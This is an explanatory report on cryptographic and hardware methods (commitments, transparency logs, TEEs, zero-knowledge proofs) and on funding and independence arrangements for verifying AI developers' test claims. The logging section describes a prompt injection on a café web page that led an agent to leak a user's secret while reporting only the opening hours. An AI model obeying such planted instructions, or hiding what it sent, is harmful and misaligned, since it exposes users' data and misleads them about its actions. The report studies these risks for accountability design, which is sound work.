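A reader who doubts an auditor's six clean reports needs evidence that doesn't depend on the auditor. Cryptography or secure hardware can supply part of that evidence for some claims about Developer X. X could publish commitments in a public log, run its tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or attach a zero-knowledge proof to a score. A commitment takes almost no computing, while a zero-knowledge proof can take dozens of times as much as the test itself.

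### Fixing a record with a hash

Suppose X wants to commit to the result of Test C on the day it runs the test, without publishing the result. It can publish a hash of the file containing the result. A common hash function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from this value, or to make two files with the same value.

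A plain hash does not hide a short record. If the file contains only the word "pass", anyone can hash "pass", "fail" and "pass with exceptions" and see which result matches the published hash. Numerical scores are hardly safer, because there are only 1,001 possible scores from 0.0 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1, and a laptop can hash all of them in well under a second.

X can prevent guessing by adding a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

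*C* = *H*(*s* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the record, *s* is the salt, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the record and salt end to end. The published value *C* is a cryptographic commitment. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine trying a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

To open the commitment, X gives an auditor the salt and the record. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with *C*. If X has edited the record since it published *C*, the values won't match.

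The commitment shows only that X had this record when it published *C*. X could publish two commitments on the same day, one to "pass" and one to "fail", and later open whichever was more convenient. An auditor should therefore ask X to label each commitment with the test and the run, and to open all of them.

### Proving that one record belongs to a set

A Merkle tree lets X commit to many records with one value. Suppose X has eight test records. It hashes each with its own salt to get *h*₁ to *h*₈, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). It repeats this with the four new values and then with the last two. X publishes the final value, called the root.

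Later X wants to show a customer record 3 but not the other seven. It hands over the record, its salt and three "sibling" hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The customer then computes:

1. *h*₃ from the record and its salt;
2. *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄);
3. *h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄);
4. *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈), which should equal the published root.

If the values match, record 3 was in the set. Each doubling of the set adds one sibling hash to the proof, so a proof for a set of a million records needs 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

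The customer still doesn't know whether the set is complete, because X could have left repeated runs of a test out of the tree.

### Transparency logs

X could also show one root to the customer and a different one to the auditor. A transparency log, a public list to which the operator can only add, makes this harder. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates, and made false ones for Google and other sites. Site owners had no public list in which they could have spotted the forgeries. Certificate Transparency gives them one:

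- the issuer sends each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it;
- the log adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the new root;
- major browsers reject certificates that lack these promises;
- site owners, or services working for them, watch the logs for certificates they never ordered.

Anyone can request a proof that the log contains a particular certificate, which works like the check on record 3. They can also request a proof that an older tree forms the beginning of the current one, which shows that the operator hasn't changed or removed any earlier entries.

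An operator could still keep two histories and show them to different people. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, call this a "split view". They distinguish it from a "rollback", in which the operator presents an old but valid history as the latest one. Readers can detect either by comparing the roots they were shown or by relying on independent witnesses.

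Certificate Transparency relies on a site's owner to recognize a false certificate in the log, since it doesn't prevent an issuer from making one. Few outsiders could recognize a false entry in a log of X's test records, because the public sees only hashes and the people who know the true results mostly work for X. An outside evaluator comes closest to the site owner's position, since it can check that X has logged the scores the evaluator obtained.

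### How a processor vouches for its software

Some claims need evidence of how X produced a record, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply it. *Attestable Audits* compares a TEE to "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The machine's owner can switch the TEE off but should not be able to read or alter what runs inside it.

Before outsiders send secrets to a TEE, they need to use remote attestation to check which software it is running. The processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that should never leave the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the outsider. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match the approved software, and the reply must include a fresh random number that the outsider supplied. Without that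 number, X could replay an attestation from an earlier session.

### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

X wants to keep M's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret. Researchers at Cambridge designed *Attestable Audits* for this situation. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and the scoring program. The rest takes four steps:

1. If M is too large for the TEE, X first sends an encrypted copy to a TEE that makes a smaller version by storing the weights less precisely, a process called quantization. The TEE hashes both versions and signs a statement that one came from the other.
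2. A fresh TEE starts up and attests to its software. X sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the system.
3. The TEE releases a single overall score, with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. It publishes both, adds the statement to a transparency log and shuts down.
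4. X serves customers from another TEE, which hashes the weights X loads and stops if they don't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A customer who receives a harmful answer could take this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

In this way neither party sees the other's files. The public can check the score's origin without seeing M or the questions.

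In the optional first step, the TEE can show that the smaller model came from M, but not that the two behave alike. In the researchers' experiments, the quantized model answered 51.4 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a more precise version running on a graphics processor (GPU). Part of the gap came from other differences in the set-up, but a difference of a few points could determine whether M crosses a danger threshold in X's policy.

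The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered summarizing articles, answering multiple-choice questions and responding to toxic messages. They measured speed in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
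|---|---|---|
| TEE on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without a TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was 110 times slower. *Attestable Audits* gives the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but by its own prices, that is the figure for the processor without a TEE.

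A test with 1,000 questions and 500 tokens per question would take this TEE about three days and cost $29, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. X could easily afford the $29, but speed and memory are greater obstacles because frontier models are far larger than the prototype's. The researchers expected the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold on GPUs with built-in TEE support, but noted in 2025 that this support did not extend across several GPUs.

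The hardware has since become more practical. In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues reported running an unquantized Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, in a TEE that included an Nvidia H100 GPU.

Everyone still has to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype was Amazon. X could run the same test on TEEs from several vendors and let readers decide which attestation to believe. That would make the score more credible, but a fault in any one of the TEEs could expose M or the questions.

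### Verdicts on secret source code

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) applies a similar idea to software whose source code is secret. Suppose X uses its own program to block dangerous requests to M. Customers can't inspect the program, so they don't know whether X left a back door in it.

Imamura's design uses two TEEs. One turns the source code into a working program and signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the hash of the program. The other runs automated checks on the same source code and signs the verdicts together with the source code's hash. These checks might include feeding the program random inputs, scanning for known faults or asking an AI to review the code. If the hashes match, a customer can conclude that the program on X's server came from the source code that received those verdicts. The software inside both TEEs must also be open to inspection,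 because otherwise customers would have to trust whoever wrote it.

The prototype only checks the syntax of a Python script, runs a security scanner on it and produces the signed result. The design could also cover a secret model, and the result might then be the model's score on a benchmark of resistance to manipulation.

A verdict's value depends on the check behind it. If the check used random inputs and none caused a failure, the verdict means only that nothing failed during that trial. Imamura also points out that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Customers should therefore specify the checks they want instead of accepting whatever the developer offers. That would stop X from choosing an easy check, but X could still change the code and rerun the check until the code passed.

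Hardware attacks have also weakened trust in the keys that sign attestations. Anyone who obtained such a key could forge a result for a test that never ran. Imamura recommends running the TEEs at a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access to the machine. If a vendor fixes a flaw and revokes the affected version of its system, results signed under that version fail the customer's check, and X must rerun the audit.

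### Logging what leaves a confidential AI service

A TEE can also enforce a record of events as they happen. Shiina and colleagues designed a system for AI services that promise to keep users' prompts secret even from the company running them. An AI agent may have to send some of that information out, such as to a search engine. Their "Confine or Declare" rule prevents anything derived from a user's data from leaving the TEE until a log has recorded its exact contents, the recipient and the reason.

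In one demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent the secret but mentioned only the opening hours in its answer. The system didn't stop the leak, but the user could find it in the log.

The log runs in its own TEE and signs its replies with a unique key. Before submitting anything, the user checks that the AI service writes to the log with that key, which prevents a split view. If records go missing, the user gets an error instead of a shortened list. A company could still declare data in a code that only it understands. The design relies on the company not risking this, since the suspicious record would remain in the log.

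Over 723 tasks, logging raised the average time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, an increase of 0.44 per cent. The agent ran in a TEE both with and without logging, so this figure excludes any delay from the TEE itself. Shiina and colleagues also compared the log with an outside record of 13,402 requests that the agent had sent, and every request matched a log entry.

X could build its testing system the same way, so that no score could leave the TEE until the log had recorded it. X could not then run a test five times and log only the best result, provided it ran all its tests inside that system.

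### How someone can check a calculation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip vendor. It relies on checking a calculation, which can be much quicker than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose X claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. A checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* instead of repeating the multiplication.

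Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but X claims that the last number is 51. The checker picks *r* = (2, 3):

- *Br* = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38);
- *A*(*Br*) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236);
- *Cr* = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 51×3) = (104, 239).

The second numbers differ, so the claim is false. X would have passed the check only if the second number in *r* had been 0. If the checker picks from two billion numbers, the chance of picking 0 there is one in two billion. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for redoing the matrix multiplication.

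X must fix its answer before it learns *r*, or it could choose a false answer that passes the check. Real systems therefore make X commit to its calculation first and then derive the random numbers from a hash of the commitment. They also run the checks on a commitment to the weights and hide the intermediate values with random numbers, so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

For one of X's tests, the proof would show that the model matching a given commitment gave certain answers to certain questions. A further proof would then establish the score, or readers could work it out by counting if the answers are public.

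### From small networks to 400 billion weights

Early systems handled only small networks. One of them, zkCNN, proved the output of image-recognition networks in 2021. In February 2024, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* demonstrated a method of proving benchmark scores, using a sample of real models and public test inputs.

Later researchers moved on to language models. *NanoZK* (2026) collects the times reported for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a measurement for Llama-2-7B, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports results for larger models. The results differ in hardware and text length, so the table shows the general trend but doesn't rank the systems.

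| System | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2 size | 67 minutes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 size | 21.8 seconds |
| zkLLM | GPT-2 size | 15.8 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 seconds |
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
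| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

Llama 4 Maverick is the largest model for which anyone had reported such a proof by November 2026. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released it on 2 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100, equivalent to the 9 seconds in the table. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than the model's full size suggests.

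FlashProve first takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and can then make proofs for roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

These are Anthropic's own measurements, but the code is public, so others can repeat them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated another published result and reached 89 per cent of the reported speed. That test used a model with only 0.27 billion weights, so it is weak evidence about Maverick.

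FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours on one H100 to prove the results of a 1,000-question multiple-choice test if each question filled the 1,024-token limit. At VerInf's speed, the same proofs would have taken about 20 months. X could therefore prove the result of a short test on a model like Maverick in a few hours. Many dangerous-capability tests are much longer, because they give a model tools and let it work on a task for hours. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the 1,024-token limit as one of FlashProve's restrictions; another is that it hides the model's weights but not its architecture.

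Solberg handled longer texts, producing a proof for 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. However, Sable reveals some information about the calculation and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. It suits open models, or cases where X trusts the auditor with some information about M.

### The proof may concern a slightly different model

Ordinary AI services use floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. A tiny difference can change the next word and everything after it. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

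Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick. No reply matched that version's top-ranked token at every position, so an honest provider's normal replies would fail a strict check.

Converting a model to whole numbers may change its test scores less than its exact wording. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. On two Qwen3 models, scores for general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the original. X could prove the whole-number version's score and publish it beside the original model's score. Readers would then have proof of the whole-number version's score and an idea of how far the original's might be from it.

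*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the ordinary calculation instead, with some tolerance for rounding. To save work, the system checks only random parts of the calculation. If a fraction σ of it is wrong, *k* random checks catch the error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. If half the calculation is wrong, ten checks catch the error 99.9 per cent of the time.

A dishonest provider could retry in private until the random checks missed the false parts. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and uses 105 checks in each of three groups. If half of a group is wrong, all 105 checks miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.

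This guarantee is too loose for a safety test. At Song's default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. X might need to change only a few answers to stay below a danger threshold. Lowering the tolerance to 10 per cent raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also at an early stage, and Song demonstrated its zero-knowledge design mainly on small models.

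Other papers try to reduce the computation needed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some layers of a model and reports one run on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to the whole calculation with a Merkle tree and opens selected entries. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the method relies on an assumption about how different models behave, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

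A zero-knowledge proof can keep the test questions secret from the public but not from X, which has to run M on them to make the proof and could then train on them before the next test. A TEE can hide them from both, which makes it better suited to secret questions despite the need to trust the vendor.

Mathematical proofs also depend on software that may contain mistakes. FlashProve comes with a slow verifier written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs, and a fast one in C++ that lacks the same guarantee. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

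### What X could prove about its tests

X claims that it ran all twelve required tests on M and acted on the results. The methods help much more with some parts of this claim than with others.

| Claim | Best technical evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| M scored 31 per cent on Test C | A TEE attestation or zero-knowledge proof | Whether Test C was a good test and M tried its best |
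| X had this report by 3 March | A salted hash in a transparency log | Whether the report was true |
| X ran all twelve tests on the released version | Twelve attested scores with the same model hash | Whether X ran some tests repeatedly |
| Customers receive the tested model | An attestation or proof with each answer | What X uses internally or gives to customers who don't check |
| X had no more dangerous model | None of the three methods | Almost everything |
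| X responded adequately to the results | A hash of the minutes | Whether the minutes are accurate and the decision was sound |

These methods can help readers check the third claim. If the hash attached to the twelfth score differs from the hash of the released version of M, anyone can see that X ran the test on a different version. Readers would notice if X described this mismatch as "requirement met", but they would still need someone to judge whether the difference between the versions matters.

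X could also keep a second, more capable model and never mention it. A log can show which models X registered, but it can't prove that there are no others. An investigator would have to look for traces of an undisclosed model in the same computing records that could reveal repeated tests.

### Hashing a false record doesn't make it true

If an engineer at an AI developer changes a failed result to a pass before anyone hashes the file, the hash, the Merkle proof and the log entry will all be valid even though the result is false. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this for scores it calculates itself, but not for incident reports or interview notes that someone types in.

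X can reduce its opportunity to lie by committing to its records as events happen. It could log M's hash before it receives the questions, then log each run when it starts and the result as soon as it ends. An auditor would ask about any start without a result. X would also have to decide to lie before it knew which facts would matter later or which other records might contradict it.

Bicakci uses early commitments in a design for public agencies that assess grant proposals with AI. The agency hashes each proposal on arrival, before any software cleans up the file. The applicant keeps a copy of the original, so an altered proposal would not match the applicant's hash. X's records would be more credible if someone outside its management also kept a copy. For example, X could give every participant in a release meeting the minutes and the salt afterward. Anyone who had objected could later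 show an auditor the original text.

Early commitment doesn't help if X writes a false record from the outset or leaves an event out of the log. A human auditor might discover this through spot checks, choosing entries at random after X had committed to them, asking X to open them, and comparing them with computer logs and the recollections of staff. A random sample of 60 from 1,000 entries would include at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time if 50 were false, but only 6 per cent of the time if one were. The auditor would also have to recognize the false entry, which would be difficult if X had falsified the supporting records too.

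Neither X nor the auditor should control the random choice. A public lottery drawn after X has published its root would work, because X could not know in advance which entries would be checked. Song offers a version in which an outside party supplies the random number. This version needs 153 checks instead of 315, partly because the provider has fewer chances to retry in private and partly because Song accepts a higher risk of error.

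Entries missing from the log are harder to find by sampling, because the auditor can't draw them. The auditor would have to start from other evidence, such as payroll records, bills for computing power or a conversation with a junior engineer, and check the log for a matching entry.

A person also has to judge whether X's decisions were sound. Bicakci writes that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", and it doesn't certify that X's managers made good decisions either. If X's scores came with proofs, an auditor would not have to rerun the tests to confirm them. The auditor could spend that time asking people who attended the release meeting whether the minutes are accurate, and judging whether X responded adequately to the results.

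## Who should choose, pay and check the verifier?

When an auditor judges whether Developer X responded adequately to a test result, the public has to rely on an opinion about documents it can't read. That opinion is worth little unless the auditor is competent to judge and would sign it even if X disliked it. Illinois and California both forbid audit fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still influence its auditor in other ways.

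### How an auditor becomes dependent on a fixed fee

Suppose X pays an auditor $2 million for a report, whatever the report concludes. An unfavourable report wouldn't reduce that fee, but X could hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe future work or access depends on favourable findings. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

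Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when more than 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees come from one client. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged each the same fee would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10, and few auditors could find that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI.

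Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent of developers. METR takes no fee, but it needs models, transcripts and staff time that only developers can provide. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. METR had admitted to a similar worry when it drafted its Hugging Face report. Neither admission shows that METR changed a conclusion, but a developer can also influence findings without disputing the text, through the access it grants. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that this access determines an evaluator's whole method.

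Most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and academics often need corporate partners for computing power. An evaluator who criticizes a developer may therefore be criticizing former colleagues or a future employer.

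Many experts also own shares in AI developers, and those who have left a privately held company may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. If long waits would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. This compromise is sensible, but the audit's whole conclusion may depend on that task.

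The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard called AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first for frontier AI evaluation. It addresses independence, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and supports their freedom to choose their methods. The forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. If every evaluator insisted on the same terms, X would have more trouble finding a lenient one. Disclosure alone helps less, because a reader who learns that an auditor earns 40 per cent of its income from X knows to be wary but not how much of the report to disbelieve.

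### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the hiring arrangement can matter. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

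Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. The treatment had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
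- the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit;
- staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

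Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had put 73 per cent of the plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted level, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range.

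Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 per cent in the treatment group. Auditors in the treatment group still reported some readings falsely, since they put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent when the colleges measured.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants in the treatment group. Because the same firms behaved differently under different contracts, the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

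The plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, but the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

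This result is less certain than the one on false reports. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

### Which part of the treatment worked?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of each change, because every plant in the treatment group received the whole package. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the control group, just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the money mattered. However, the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have changed then. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked by a repeat measurement also became more accurate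 at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected checks there.

Duflo and colleagues expect some parts of the Gujarat reform to fail on their own. A flat fee does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover proper measurements. A legislature that adopted only one part for AI auditors could not cite Gujarat as evidence that the part would work alone.

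### What changes with only a few developers

Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the experiment each year, but only a handful of organizations can evaluate a frontier developer in depth. If the state chose X's auditor by lottery, it might pick a cybersecurity firm for an audit mainly about biology. Restricting the draw to biology experts could leave only one candidate. The state could instead draw the lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists, although X would want to know who they were.

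An overseer would do better to repeat part of every audit, such as two of X's twelve tests and one interview, than to repeat one whole audit in five. If X had one audit a year, the overseer would check X's auditor only about once every five years, and X might replace M several times between checks.

Paying auditors for accuracy requires something to measure, so it suits scores much better than judgements about conduct. Two teams can measure the same chimney or rerun Test C and compare their results. But they may honestly disagree about whether X acted adequately on a result, and paying them to agree would reward an auditor for guessing the other team's opinion.

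Honest reports in Gujarat also had consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants that later submitted audits. A fine of $1 million, the most Illinois can impose for a first violation, is a much weaker threat to a large AI developer, so better audits might tell the public more about X without changing what X does. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

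### Who could pay?

| Who pays | Who chooses the verifier | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Quick, and needs no new institution | Lenient auditors win repeat business |
| A fund that several developers share | The fund's managers | No single developer can withhold the fee | Developers may control the fund together |
| The developer, at a fixed rate | State officials | The developer can't shop for an auditor | Officials need expertise and may have favourites |
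| An insurer or large customer | The insurer or customer | The payer loses money if the verifier misses something | The payer may ignore harm to other people |
| Taxpayers | The government, which runs the evaluator | No commercial client | Politicians control the budget and leadership |

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to a shared AI Assessment Fund. Donations have helped pay for independent assessments so far, but they are unpredictable. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

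A shared fund would make it harder for X to punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But an evaluator that embarrassed every contributor could lose its main source of income at once. Independent trustees and multi-year grants would reduce that risk. Developers could also refuse to contribute and still benefit from the industry's better reputation, unless a law made everyone pay.

An insurer's interest in strict audits stops at the limit of its policy. If X's policy pays at most $500 million, a $50 billion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $500 million one, so the insurer may prefer an auditor who concentrates on frequent, smaller losses. Large customers are similarly limited, because they mostly want to know whether M will harm their own business. A government that buys AI can take a wider view, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that public purchasers require audits.

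Public money doesn't guarantee independence, as the US testing unit CAISI shows. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It lost a director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

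Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Government testing can work well in other fields. For example, the US road-safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data, the Associated Press notes. An AI evaluator would need similar freedom to publish, a secure budget and a director whom politicians could not easily remove.

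The arrangement closest to the Gujarat treatment would combine a compulsory charge on developers, an outside body that assigns the auditor, and repeated checks. Brundage and colleagues don't go that far, but they call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the company they audit, with progress by the end of 2026.

### What California's experts recommended

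On 18 November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting its emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's central recommendation is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models.

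This would be a large change from SB 813, which makes using independent verification organizations (IVOs) voluntary. The report recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or technical skill. It also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them, according to CalMatters.

Under a California proposal, licensed organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California officials would see more than Illinois officials, who may receive only the redacted audit report. The public would see more only if the state also required publication.

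The report also suggests a less convincing funding idea, which is to add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and use it to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service. If the state let evaluators use CalCompute, they could rely less on developers' computers. But the surcharge would make a thorough audit more expensive, which gives X another reason to want a small one. A charge based on X's revenue would avoid this.

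The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification into law. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. Neither man endorsed having the state assign auditors in the statements that reporters quoted. The field is small, and Cuéllar had co-written the 2023 proposal for a national model registry with Hadfield.

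On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week to prepare agencies for new AI laws. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom wanted a special session so that the laws could take effect immediately. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reported that Chris Micheli, a legislative expert, thought a December session unlikely and expected the new legislature to take up AI in January.

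### An auditor of auditors

Licensing auditors helps only if someone examines their work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit would write auditing standards, certify auditors, examine their audits and withdraw credentials. The government would have the final say over the standards, which would give them legitimacy, but the nonprofit could still revise its methods as quickly as the private sector does.

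They also suggest a separate accreditation programme with different levels and endorsements for specific subjects, so an auditor could be endorsed for biology but not for information security. This is more useful to a reader than a single licence, because an organization that excels at testing models may know little about how a company protects its weights.

The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from wider auditing. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but the group that writes the final rules should include people who don't expect to work under those rules.

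### Objections to mandatory audits

**Standards may be set too early.** If a law requires today's tests, auditors may keep running them after they stop measuring anything important. Brundage and colleagues admit that no accepted set of criteria for frontier AI is detailed enough, and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". That wording fits the industry's preference for flexibility, but it could also let a developer avoid an uncomfortable assessment by calling it inappropriate.

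This objection is strong against a law that sets a pass mark for biology tests, but much weaker against one that requires an auditor to check whether X ran the twelve tests it promised. The law could start with that check and let auditors choose their methods for the rest.

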